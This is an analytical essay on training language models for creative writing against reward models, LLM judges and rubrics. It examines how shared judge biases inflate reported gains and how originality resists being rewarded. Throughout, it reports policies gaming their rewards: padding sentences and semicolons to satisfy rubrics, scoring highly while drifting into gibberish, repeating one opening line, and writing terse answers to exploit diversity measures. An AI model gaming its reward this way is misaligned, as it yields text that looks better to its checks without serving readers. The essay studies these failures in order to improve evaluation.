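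Li and colleagues have the best evidence that training against a story judge can please readers. Their annotators compared stories for 300 new prompts, and the trained model won 72% of comparisons against a model with the same earlier training, which isolates the effect of the reward. The trained model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59% of comparisons and lost in 25%. This is weaker evidence of the reward's effect, because the team had first trained their model on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and then on excerpts from published novels.

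It is less clear whose taste the model learned. In their main text, Li and colleagues say screenwriters made the original labels, but in an appendix they say language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 annotated the preference data. The descriptions could both be partly right, since the team used human and machine labels at different stages. They also collected ratings of coherence, creativity and engagement but published only the overall win rates, so the gain may not have been in creativity. Their task left limited room for creativity, since each prompt supplied the characters, the previous plot and an outline of what should happen next.

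The people in Jia and colleagues' study clearly preferred the trained model to the one it started from, by 47 prompts to 13, with 106 ties. Their judgments gave much weaker support to the claim that a pairwise reward beats a scalar one, because a result of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance. Nobody ran a human comparison of the two policies that produced the padding figures, both of which started from a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

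Liao and colleagues had people rate 200 sets of responses, but they compared the policies on overall performance, which their guidelines define largely as practical value and how little editing a text needs. Some of the tasks were also far from fiction, so a model can improve at them without becoming a better storyteller. In one, a doctor replies to a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply must begin and end with given sentences.

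The paper's summary reports a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by experts, but its results section gives 45.5% against the policy trained on writing quality alone and 33.5% against one trained on a simple average of the two rewards. The lower figures may still represent real improvements, because many comparisons ended in ties, but the paper doesn't explain why they are so far from 72.75%.

*UniCreative* reports no human evaluation of its stories. It says its judge agrees closely with expert evaluations, citing the judge's 80.7% accuracy on *LitBench*, a benchmark it describes as annotated by experts but whose labels come from Reddit votes. Elsewhere the paper describes the same figure as agreement with commercial language models. However, its scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 match the ones that Fein and colleagues measured against the Reddit votes, so the 80.7% almost certainly measures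 agreement with those votes too.

### When the examiner shares the judge's taste

When a developer uses one language model to judge stories during training and another to test the result, the test is independent only if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose training teaches a policy to put a simile in every paragraph and changes nothing else. Readers think the stories are no better, but the training judge scores them one point higher for the similes. If the test judge's bias toward similes is half as strong, it will score them half a point higher, and the developer will report an improvement that comes entirely from the shared bias.

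A larger or more accurate examiner doesn't solve this problem if it has the same bias as the judge. Showing beforehand that the two usually agree doesn't help either, because high agreement could mean that both give higher scores to good writing or that both give higher scores to similes.

Raychev and colleagues' reference judge was closely related to the judges it was used to examine. It came from the same model family, had supplied their labels, and was itself a verdict-only model. The team suggests that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original preferences when they read unfamiliar text. If so, the verdict-only judges might have trained policies that suited the reference judge in particular, and their success in seven of eight settings would be weak evidence of the stories' quality.

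The team checked this with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they hadn't trained on the votes. It compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings and chose the verdict-only policy's story 42 times out of 80, close to the 40 expected from random choice. The reference judge's ratings would have predicted about 60. Part of the shortfall could be noise, since the new judge compared each pair in only one order. Even so, the advantage of verdict-only judges appears much smaller with the new judge, and it may not exist.

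The verdict-only policy had the worst result, in the setting where 94% of its stories shared an opening line. The second judge chose its story 17 times out of 40. The shared opening probably doesn't explain this, because the second judge also saw only one prompt at a time, so it couldn't see the line repeated across stories.

The same doubt applies to the finding that a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model produced better stories. As the team lowered the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The stricter penalties may have prevented the policy from learning to write well. But a weak penalty also lets a policy fit the training judge's preferences more closely, and a reference judge with similar preferences would then rate its stories higher.

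Language models can fail badly at judging writing, as Jia and colleagues' results show. They tested their policies on WritingBench, where a language model scores texts against criteria written for each prompt. The policy that had begun to produce gibberish scored 8.87 out of 10, the highest of the nine models and variants they compared. DeepSeek-R1, a respected reasoning model, scored 8.55. *UniCreative*'s headline result, the rise from 77.1 to 82.4, comes from the same benchmark, rescaled to 100. That rise alone can't show that the stories improved, although *UniCreative*'s developers may have used a different model for scoring.

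*UniCreative* risks another form of circularity. Some of its training prompts were created with the same method as WritingBench's prompts, so training on them could raise the model's score on that benchmark even if its writing did not improve elsewhere.

One automatic evaluator, however, gave the gibberish-prone policy a low score. It was a separate reward model that Jia and colleagues had trained on human annotations of responses to the company's own test prompts. They report that its scores correlate strongly with people's judgements. An automatic evaluator can evidently be useful when it is trained on people's opinions of the kind of text it will evaluate, though it would still need new labels as the policies' outputs change.

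### The dispute over GPT-5's fiction

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known possible example of a model trained to please story judges. Its fiction drew complaints about ornate images that make no sense on a second reading. Heilig found in tests that GPT models give high ratings to literary-sounding nonsense, and infers that OpenAI trained GPT-5 against model judges that did the same, and that GPT-5 therefore learned to write what models like itself rate highly.

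The inference has some support. The preference persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which fits Heilig's warning, reported by The Star, that models could pass it on by judging one another's work. But it would also have persisted if each version had learned it from similar text, or if OpenAI had reused older models' answers as training examples. A model that both overrates and writes ornate prose may have learned the two habits from the same training data, without any judge being involved.

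Human preferences could also have contributed, since lay readers in the cue-word study favoured a varied vocabulary too. A reward model fitted to such readers could push a policy towards a far richer vocabulary than they would have liked. The result might look just like fiction written for a machine judge, even though all the original labels came from people.

A user on OpenAI's forum proposed a simpler cause in a post titled *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*. Temperature is a setting that, when raised, makes a model pick improbable words more often, and each such word makes the text harder to continue sensibly. The user's example is a courier who "winked like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life". The user doubts that couriers do this and thinks "winked" must have been an improbable choice.

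Temperature could explain an occasional odd word, but it explains the whole pattern poorly. It affects how a model picks words when it writes, so it can't explain why GPT models gave consistently high ratings to nonsense that Heilig had written. Errors caused by temperature should also vary from one attempt to the next, whereas a habit learned in training should produce similar images repeatedly. One example, such as the winking courier, can't distinguish the two explanations, but one could generate many stories from the same prompt and check whether the odd images recur.

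OpenAI has disclosed little that would settle the dispute. According to Purohit's *Can AI Write Creatively?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on social media in March 2025 that the company had trained a model that was good at creative writing. When the newsletter Every republished Purohit's piece after GPT-5's release, its editor, Kate Lee, wrote that it was unclear whether the model was GPT-5 or one that OpenAI never released. Altman's announcement doesn't show what OpenAI rewarded or whether a person or a model did the judging.

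The goblin episode makes Heilig's explanation more plausible, since a reward for style at OpenAI spread a verbal habit well beyond its intended setting. But that episode involved later models and a chatbot personality rather than fiction. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it rewarded fiction when it trained GPT-5, so Heilig's explanation remains a guess.

The Chinese companies have published far more about their methods. Tencent's team says its writing reward came from 200,000 pairs of texts, with people choosing the better text in each pair for its quality, style and adherence to the request. Alibaba's and Baidu's teams give their reward formulas and describe how they trained their judges. However, these papers describe research models and don't establish how the companies train their public chatbots.

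## Why is originality harder to reward than polish?

*UniCreative* says the main challenge in short creative texts is to avoid safe, predictable wording, yet its reward has no term for novelty. Originality raises four problems that polish mostly doesn't, and they need different remedies.

### What counts as original

Creativity researchers usually require a creative idea to be both new and good. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known definitions. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger call an idea creative if it is original and effective, while the philosopher Margaret Boden requires it to be new, surprising and valuable. Under either definition, a page of random words isn't creative because it has no value, nor is a competent retelling of *Cinderella*, since it isn't new.

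"New" also needs a reference point. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who had them from ideas that are new in human history. If a child thinks of ending a story with "it was all a dream", the idea is new only in the first sense. Albalak and colleagues measure only this first kind of newness in language models, because a developer can keep a record of what a model has written, but nobody can check a story against everything ever written.

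### When readers disagree

In an invented example, every reader gives a polished story 7 out of 10. Three readers in ten give an unusual story 10, and the rest give it 5.

| Measure | Polished story | Unusual story |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7 | 6.5 |
| Comparisons won | 70% | 30% |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.85 | 0 |
| Readers who give it a 10 | 0% | 30% |

Three readers in ten prefer the unusual story, so its Bradley–Terry score is 0.85 lower than the other story's, because ln(0.3/0.7) is −0.85. Training then exaggerates the readers' preference. If a model starts by writing both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the formula for the trained policy predicts that only about one story in 4,800 will be unusual.

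A developer could score stories by the share of readers who give them a 10 instead of averaging the ratings, and this would reverse the result. Averaging also works against anything that divides readers, such as gore or puns, so it is a particular problem for originality only if original writing is especially divisive.

Some evidence suggests that originality is harder to reward than polish. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers examine expressions in short passages, about half from *The New Yorker* and half by language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it novel and thought it made sense both alone and in context. Three writers usually judged each expression.

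Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, only 9% of individual judgements were "creative", but 21% of the expressions were judged creative by at least one writer. If the writers had agreed perfectly, both figures would have been 9%. If they had judged independently, with the same chance of calling each expression creative, the second would have been about 23%. The writers therefore agreed very little about which rare expressions were creative, and a majority vote would have rejected most of the expressions that at least one writer considered creative.

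Experts may disagree less about the originality of whole stories. They agreed fairly well on which of the *New Yorker* and machine-written stories offered an original idea, though the two groups of stories differed widely in quality.

Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. For *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200,000 human responses to creativity tests. They removed raters whose scores seemed uninformative, then trained only on responses whose creativity scores had full agreement. This would have excluded the unusual story in the example, and they acknowledge that it may hide genuine disagreement.

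### When the judge sees one story

A judge that scores one story or compares two can't detect that the policy has written the same opening a thousand times. This is how one policy came to start 94% of its stories with the same line.

Albalak and colleagues use the term "creative paradox" for a broader version of this problem, in which rewarding a fresh idea makes the model repeat it until it is no longer fresh. Suppose one draft in 100 tells a ghost story from the house's point of view, and the judge gives it a high score. After training, most drafts might use that point of view. Each would still score highly, because the judge doesn't see the other drafts.

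This problem is fairly easy to reduce because the developer has all the policy's drafts and can compare them. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes an early step, which is to compare groups of outputs during training instead of single ones. The method produced better-rated fiction than its single-sample equivalent.

Comparing a story with other people's work is harder. A program can search the web for a phrase, but there is no equally simple search for a plot. A large language model may still recognise an old plot from its training data.

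### When the training data has few similar stories

Suppose one story in 1,000 is written as a list of recipes. Such stories would then appear about 88 times in the nearly 44,000 pairs of stories in *LitBench*'s training set. A reward model would have to learn from the few noisy votes on them whether the form can work and what separates a good example from a bad one, while it has tens of thousands of votes on conventional stories.

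With so little evidence, the reward model has to score recipe stories using features it has already learned. If it underrates them, the policy writes fewer, and the developer may never notice the loss. If it overrates them, the policy writes more, including bad ones. Training therefore tends to remove good unusual stories that the reward model underrates and produce more of the bad ones it overrates. The gibberish in Alibaba's scalar-reward run may be an example of overrating.

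The benchmarks for story judges don't appear to report accuracy separately for common and unusual stories, so it is hard to say how serious this problem is. StoryReward was slightly more accurate than overall on prompts where the best story stood out mainly for its creativity. That is mildly reassuring, but the most creative of four stories may still be a familiar kind of story. Collecting more labels on unusual stories should help, whereas more labels wouldn't solve the problem of averaging because they would only measure the same disagreement more precisely.

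### When rare wording makes no sense

Replacing the judge with a program that rewards rare wording may not help, because Tutone and colleagues found that such measures barely correlate with readers' ratings.

Saakyan and colleagues' data help explain why originality is harder to reward than polish. Rare wording was a real signal, since the odds that a writer would call an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity. But their headline finding is that about 91% of the expressions with the rarest wording weren't judged creative. That share is high partly because the writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel.

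Rare wording is still a poor basis for a reward. About a quarter of the creative expressions used more common wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for conveying a couple's emotional distance. In the open models' passages, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to make sense in context, but human writing showed no such pattern. Rewarding rare wording would probably produce more expressions that don't fit their context, such as GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

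Adding an LLM judge to catch the nonsense may not be enough. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find expressions that writers had marked as novel or as not fitting. They measured its performance with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the marked expressions and makes few false picks. GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100 for novel expressions but only about 14 for those that didn't fit, compared with 10 and 2 for random picks. Disagreement among the writers limits both scores. Even so, training against a judge that notices novelty more reliably than nonsense is risky.

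### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, tried to reward originality without paying for strangeness alone. They started with stories from r/WritingPrompts and used upvotes to form preference pairs for DPO. A program then turned each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning or style, and measured its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. They call this distance the story's deviation, and multiply each pair's training loss by the winner's deviation:

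loss = −deviation of winner × ln P(winner preferred to loser)

They rescale the deviations so that the most typical story for a prompt has a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. A winner with a weight of 2 therefore counts twice as much as an average one. A losing story gains nothing from being strange, which gives some protection against incoherence.

The method could also correct for averaging if the developer made each reader's choice a separate pair. In the invented example, the unusual story would then win 30% of the pairs, and training would favour it once its weight was more than 7/3 of the polished story's. But Chung and colleagues used vote totals, which give one winner per pair of stories. The polished story would win, and the unusual story's weight would never be used. As they applied it, the method amplifies unusual stories that are already popular.

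An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained using deviation in both meaning and style, wrote four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. Its stories were almost as varied in meaning as the human-written ones, and a reward model trained on upvotes scored their quality close to that of GPT-4o's stories.

One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone newly promoted or crowned who doubts themselves. The trained model wrote about a troubled president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. Judging from the summaries, two of these have no king at all, so some of the variety may have come from ignoring the prompt.

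In a blind test, five of the researchers compared sets of four stories, reading summaries, so they were judging the ideas rather than the prose. They thought the trained model's set had the best story 68% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o's, and they always found it more varied. Against a model trained with ordinary DPO, it had the best story 50% of the time to the other model's 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage over GPT-4o may therefore come more from training on Reddit stories than from the weighting.

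In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) later trained a model with the same method on their own data. Human raters gave its stories 1.79 out of 5 for quality, and an automatic check classed fewer than 2% of them as complete. A summary could easily make an unfinished story sound interesting, so this result may be compatible with the earlier one. But their main comparison doesn't include an ordinary DPO model, so the poor results may come from how they trained this model rather than from the weighting.

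When there were at most four stories per prompt, the weighting lowered quality, probably because many winners had a weight of 0 and contributed nothing to training. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead selects pairs in which the winner is unusual and the loser typical. In Chung and colleagues' comparison, this method produced less variety than their weighting.

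### Rewarding variety directly

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, the weight also includes novelty, surprise and quality. The measures are crude. Surprise is measured as perplexity. Novelty is measured as how far the spread of a text's word meanings is from the average in either direction, so an unusually monotonous text counts as novel. In 320 blind comparisons of short sentence-completion answers, people preferred the version weighted for diversity, novelty and surprise to every baseline, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality term made the results slightly worse.

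Solati Dehkordi and Lampos give a draft a bonus for variety only if it meets a minimum standard of quality. It must pass at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no commentary about itself. The bonus depends on how much the draft's genre, tone, style and names differ from those of nine other drafts for the same prompt.

Human raters gave the resulting stories 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival method that rewards quality and variety of meaning together. It scored 4.01 for quality but 2.82 for variety. This is good evidence that a developer can increase variety without a visible loss of quality, at least in small models.

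But rewarding variety doesn't ensure originality. A stock western, a stock romance and a stock horror story would earn a high bonus because they differ from one another. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos say that their work addresses diversity, not creativity in the broader sense. The bonus also compares only drafts for the same prompt, so a policy could reuse the same ten heroes for every prompt without penalty. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening can still converge under training methods meant to preserve diversity.

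Albalak and colleagues show how easily a policy can exploit a measure of distance. They trained one model directly on quality multiplied by diversity, with and without an extra reward for differing from the starting model's answers. Their alternative, creative priming, trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt and leaves the answering model unchanged. The table shows results for 100 open-ended prompts with 64 answers each. The last column counts distinct answers after removing those that were weak or too close to the starting model's.

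| Method | Quality (of 100) | Diversity (of 100) | Distinct answers | Distinct, good and unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Direct training | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Direct training, extra reward for difference | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Creative priming, extra reward for difference | 85.7 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Direct training made the answers terse. When asked what a time traveller notices first, the starting model wrote a paragraph, while the directly trained model wrote one line about neon and advertisements. The two answers are a large distance apart, though the second shows very little invention. The hint-writing model produced a hint about an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answer described an obsidian tablet threaded with glowing metal. *Diverse, not Short* addresses a similar problem by choosing training pairs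 that control for length.

When Albalak and colleagues increased the number of drafts per prompt from 8 to 64, direct training moved further from the starting model, but quality fell to 69.1 and distinct answers to 24.5. They see this as evidence for the creative paradox. Ordinary reward hacking also explains it, because the reward favored distance from the starting model and the policy had an easy way to increase it. Language models did all the scoring, so the advantage of priming still needs to be tested with human readers.

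Another approach avoids measuring novelty by drawing on the looser style of models that have only learned to predict text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research in which such models did better at creative writing than versions given further training, known as post-training. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a model to switch into that style for parts of a text. Annotators rated its writing more creative than that of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases.

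### What if most readers want competence?

Seven in ten readers preferred the polished story in the invented example, so a developer might reasonably ask why training should produce anything else. Real lay readers also favoured familiar content in the cue-word study. Saakyan and colleagues analysed 450 crowd votes between chatbot answers and found that answers with more expressions that GPT-5 flagged as ill-fitting tended to lose. Novel expressions were weakly associated with winning, though this may be due to chance. These voters seem to have cared most about whether the text made sense, and the votes show no sign that they disliked novelty.

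For a single story, this is a good argument for rewarding competence. But someone who chooses the polished story once may still get bored of reading similar stories every evening, and a preference pair can't record that boredom.

A personal reward model predicts one reader's scores instead of the average. In the example, using one to choose each reader's story would give three readers the unusual story and seven the polished one, for an average score of 7.9, compared with 7 if everyone got the polished story. The model would only need to sort these readers into two groups, which might take a few ratings from each reader, but real tastes differ in many more ways. *UniCreative*'s judge already adapts its criteria to the request, such as a plot twist for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, but not to the reader.

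The developer could also reach 7.9 without a personal model by offering everyone both stories and letting them choose. This is the best practical case for rewarding variety, though variety isn't the same as originality.

Personal reward models, each trained on one reader's ratings, wouldn't solve the other problems. Each would have few ratings to learn from, and a model that learns someone's favourite kind of story may keep rewarding it. The model would also need a record of what that person has already read. It could then at least estimate whether an idea is new to that reader, which is much easier than estimating whether it is new to literature.

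## What has brought automatic judging or model writing closer to expert taste?

Developers need a judge both to weight unusual winners more heavily and to have WQRM pick one edit out of twenty. They can also do without one and train a model to imitate good writers directly. In the best test of this, writers with postgraduate training in fiction preferred the model's imitations to those written by their peers. Researchers at Meta instead kept the judge and rewrote its criteria until it favored expert writing.

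### Training on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and models got the same prompts, each asking for up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The prompts also described in detail what should happen in the passage.

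In one condition, the models received only instructions and a few examples. In the other, the team fine-tuned a separate ChatGPT model on the complete works of each of 30 authors. This kind of fine-tuning needs no reward model. It adjusts the model's weights to make each next word in the author's text more probable. The loss rises whenever the model gives a low probability to something the author wrote, so the model can't drop the author's odd choices the way a policy trained for reward can.

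Readers then compared one human and one machine passage without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online served as general readers.

The study reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. For style, the experts' ratio after fine-tuning was 8.16. That figure divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, which in a choice between two passages squares the ordinary odds:

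odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of comparisons that the machine won, so an odds ratio of 8.16 means it won 74% of them. The table gives this share for each group and question, with the prompting column calculated from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Machine won, prompting only | Machine won, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
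| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled how often experts preferred the machine's text. They chose it for quality 58% of the time, which is a modest lead, and the true figure could be as low as 52%. General readers already thought the machine's text was better written when it was produced by prompting alone, so fine-tuning brought the two groups into agreement, which almost nothing else in this field has done.

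*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to report the same experiment. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases with prompting and the machine text in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures may be further from an even split than the table's because they count the majority verdict on each pair instead of each reader's choice. Either way, the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

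### What the readers said they were judging

Lay readers and experts both explained their choices in a few sentences and pointed to passages in the text. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity. They often called a passage "easier to follow", or said that it moved them without saying how. Experts wrote about narrative voice, a character's inner life, imagery and syntax, and about whether a technique served the passage's meaning.

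The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 with prompting and 0.67 after fine-tuning, while the general readers' was 0.08 and 0.12. One general reader's verdict on a pair was therefore almost no help in predicting another's, even though the group as a whole tended to prefer the machine's writing. A reward model trained on such labels could learn that overall preference quite easily but would learn little else.

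Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that a machine had written the text. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. With prompting, the higher the probability Pangram gave that a passage was machine-written, the less likely experts were to choose it. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of this effect. After fine-tuning, the share was 1.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

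The team concludes that fine-tuning removes the quirks rather than hiding them. That seems broadly right, but clichés explain only a small part of what the experts disliked, since more than 80% of the penalty came from something the style measures didn't capture. The 1.3% is also hard to interpret, because hardly any penalty was left to explain after fine-tuning.

Training a model on one author and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81, and the imitations were no better for authors with more published work. With expert and general readers pooled, they preferred the model's writing in more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and this preference was statistically significant for 21 of them.

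Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers that they had preferred machine-written passages. Some questioned their criteria, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine prose from human prose. Some began to locate the value of writing in the process and the intention behind it. This complicates training on expert taste, because experts' blind judgments may now differ from the ones they make when they know how a passage was written. A reward model can learn only the blind judgments, since the text doesn't reveal the intention behind it.

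### Short passages in borrowed voices

The human competitors were imitating too. A young novelist asked to write like Annie Ernaux isn't using the voice they have spent years developing, whereas the model had trained on everything Ernaux had published. So the study shows that a fine-tuned model can write a better pastiche than a talented graduate student, but not that the model is the better writer.

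The prompts described passages from real books. If the model had trained on those passages, it could have reused an image or a turn of events without copying a sentence. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the output as non-verbatim, but that doesn't rule out this kind of reuse.

The study used short excerpts because an excerpt is enough to show voice and quality, and because the models of the time couldn't sustain a long narrative. But comparing 450-word passages can't reveal faults that only appear in longer work. In a thread on The Motte, a discussion forum, one user who had tried to generate longer stories complained that models write in chunks of under 1,000 words and end each with a small climax, even where the tension should still be rising.

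The result is less encouraging for originality than for quality, because readers judged style and quality but nobody asked them whether a passage did anything new. A perfect imitation of Han Kang would differ from ordinary machine prose, but its style would not be new. A developer could train 30 such models with 30 distinct voices, and each voice would still be copied from an existing writer.

Imitation also doesn't give the developer a judge, so they have no score for choosing between two drafts or for improving on the author being imitated. Meta's researchers tried to build a judge from the same kind of material, books and papers by expert writers.

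### Rubrics learned from expert writing

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics, or lists of criteria, as the reward in training. This is a middle ground between rewarding answers that can be checked and rewarding outputs by preference rankings alone. Developers can read a rubric to see what the policy is rewarded for. But someone has to write the rubric, and one written by a language model may contain the same preferences that made the model a poor judge.

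In *Aligning Autoresearch*, language models ranked machine-written sections of research papers above the experts' own. Meta's team removed one section at a time from published papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. The replacement won 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged, and it scored higher every time under machine-written rubrics.

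The team then tried to learn better rubrics without collecting any new labels. They assumed that an expert's section is better than a model's attempt at it, and looked for criteria that would produce that result:

1. A language model reads the paper without the missing section and writes a rubric for judging that section, following a set of general instructions.
2. A judge scores the expert's section and the model's section against the rubric.
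3. A second language model sees the gap between the scores and the cases where the machine won, then revises the general instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour.
4. The cycle repeats several times, and the team keeps the best version of the instructions.

The second model was prompted to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit on the instructions kept it from adding more and more requirements.

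This worked surprisingly well with very little data. The first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with five of the papers held back for checking. On those five, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

The early rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. A model that crammed the whole paper into its introduction scored well, while the expert lost marks for deliberately leaving things out. The later rubrics rewarded selection, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

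Meta's team checked whether the rubrics had only learned to recognise machine prose, as seems to have happened with StoryReward's first design, which also paired human writing directly with machine writing. They sorted human papers into three levels of writing quality. The best-written papers led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. A rubric that only detected human authorship would have given all three groups about the same lead, so this is good evidence that the rubrics also respond to quality. The team doesn't report the same check for stories.

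The learned story rubrics also need a capable judge. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model applied them, it still scored the machine's continuations about half a point above the human ones, while the stronger judges favoured the human authors.

### From research papers to stories

Meta's team also applied the method to fiction. They took public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, cut each one off mid-scene, and had the model continue it in the same voice. They learned the rubrics from books by prize-winning authors, favouring each author's less-read books and dropping any passage that a model could partly recite from memory. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO against these rubrics.

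Training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2 on a scale where the human author's continuation scores 10. Claude Opus 5, the best of the commercial models without this training, scored 6.8. In a blind comparison, members of the team preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's 19 times out of 20. For research papers, where they judged sections of their own work, they preferred the trained model 16 to 2.

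Those 38 judgements are the only human evidence. In September 2026 Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work on social media, claiming that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) compared that claim with the 38 judgements and noted that no one outside Meta had tested the method.

The trained model beat the untrained one 19 to 1, which is far too lopsided to be luck, but the untrained model was a weak opponent. It did not follow the style of the story and used similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth", so a model could win by avoiding them. Nobody compared the trained model with the human authors or with a leading commercial model. The judges had also built the system, and the trained model's sentences were on average twice as long as the untrained model's, so the judges may often have guessed which model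 wrote which text.

The task has the same limit as the fine-tuning study, because a good continuation matches a voice someone else established. The standard is also old, since most books in the American public domain date from about a century ago. A policy trained on these rubrics could learn to write like a respected novelist of the 1920s, which might please expert readers today but would hardly be new.

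The method improved Wikipedia articles much less, raising the score only from 2.7 to 4.0. The team attributes this partly to the judge used in training. The policy also received only a title and a section heading, and training in style can't supply missing facts.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy rewarded by a rubric can satisfy the criteria without writing better, as Meta's own results show. The team learned three successive sets of rubrics for research papers, each aimed at the weaknesses remaining in the latest version of the policy. After training on the first set alone, the policy's score on that set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human experts' 10. Its score on the second set, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0.

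A second round of training on both sets brought the score on the second set back to 10.4. The score on the third set rose from 8.4 to 9.6, which is real evidence of improvement because the policy had not trained on that set. For stories, however, the team ran only one round and tested the policy on the same rubrics it had trained on. The 8.2 for stories is therefore comparable to the 11.0 for papers, and a second set of story rubrics might have exposed a similar loss.

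The policy's prose also changed in ways that the rubrics didn't penalise. The table compares its story continuations with the human originals. The last column shows the results when the team added a second reward, calculated by a program, for matching the human author on features such as sentence length and punctuation.

| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward only | Rubric and program |
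|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The original model's sentences were too short, and training on the rubric made them far too long. It also overcorrected the use of semicolons. Presumably the judge rated long sentences with semicolons as more literary, and the rubric set no limit on either. The program reversed most of this overshoot, and the rubric score didn't change. The judge evidently scored 20-word and 27-word sentences the same, though most readers would notice the difference within a page.

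Another weakness is that longer sections scored higher. Without a word limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, so the team set a target length for every task. The models then spent much of their reasoning counting words.

Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, also warned of over-optimisation against rubrics in September 2026. It proposed a remedy called rubric dropout, which borrows from a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. Rubric dropout presumably hides some criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on satisfying any particular one.

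Selection alone can also make writing worse. The LessWrong post *on slop 1* describes using a language model judge to choose the best of many rewritten paragraphs and ending up with one worse than the original. In a blind test, the author preferred human-written text to the model's rewrites 90% of the time, while the judge preferred it 5% of the time.

Doing the opposite of what such a reliably wrong judge recommends doesn't work, the post explains. When the scores are skewed, picking the lowest-scoring of many drafts isn't the mirror image of picking the highest, and the lowest-scoring paragraphs may simply be broken. The post turns instead to two graders, the first a program that counts known verbal tics. That should help with the tics on its list, but a selector would then favour drafts whose tics aren't on it.

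### The Unslop contest

In spring 2026 a company called Hyperstition ran the Unslop contest, which invited people to get better fiction out of AI. The company had recently released 5,000 machine-written novels about friendly AI for future models to train on, and it admitted that AI fiction was bad. *Machining Friction*, by a semifinalist named Horst, quotes the contest rules. Applicants first explained what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. Those who survived two rounds of cuts received a paid subscription to Claude or another model and had until 30 April to build a system that would write a story of under 10,000 words. They could use any method they liked, but they could not edit the model's output or take shortcuts such as pasting in a Hemingway story and asking the model to set it on Mars.

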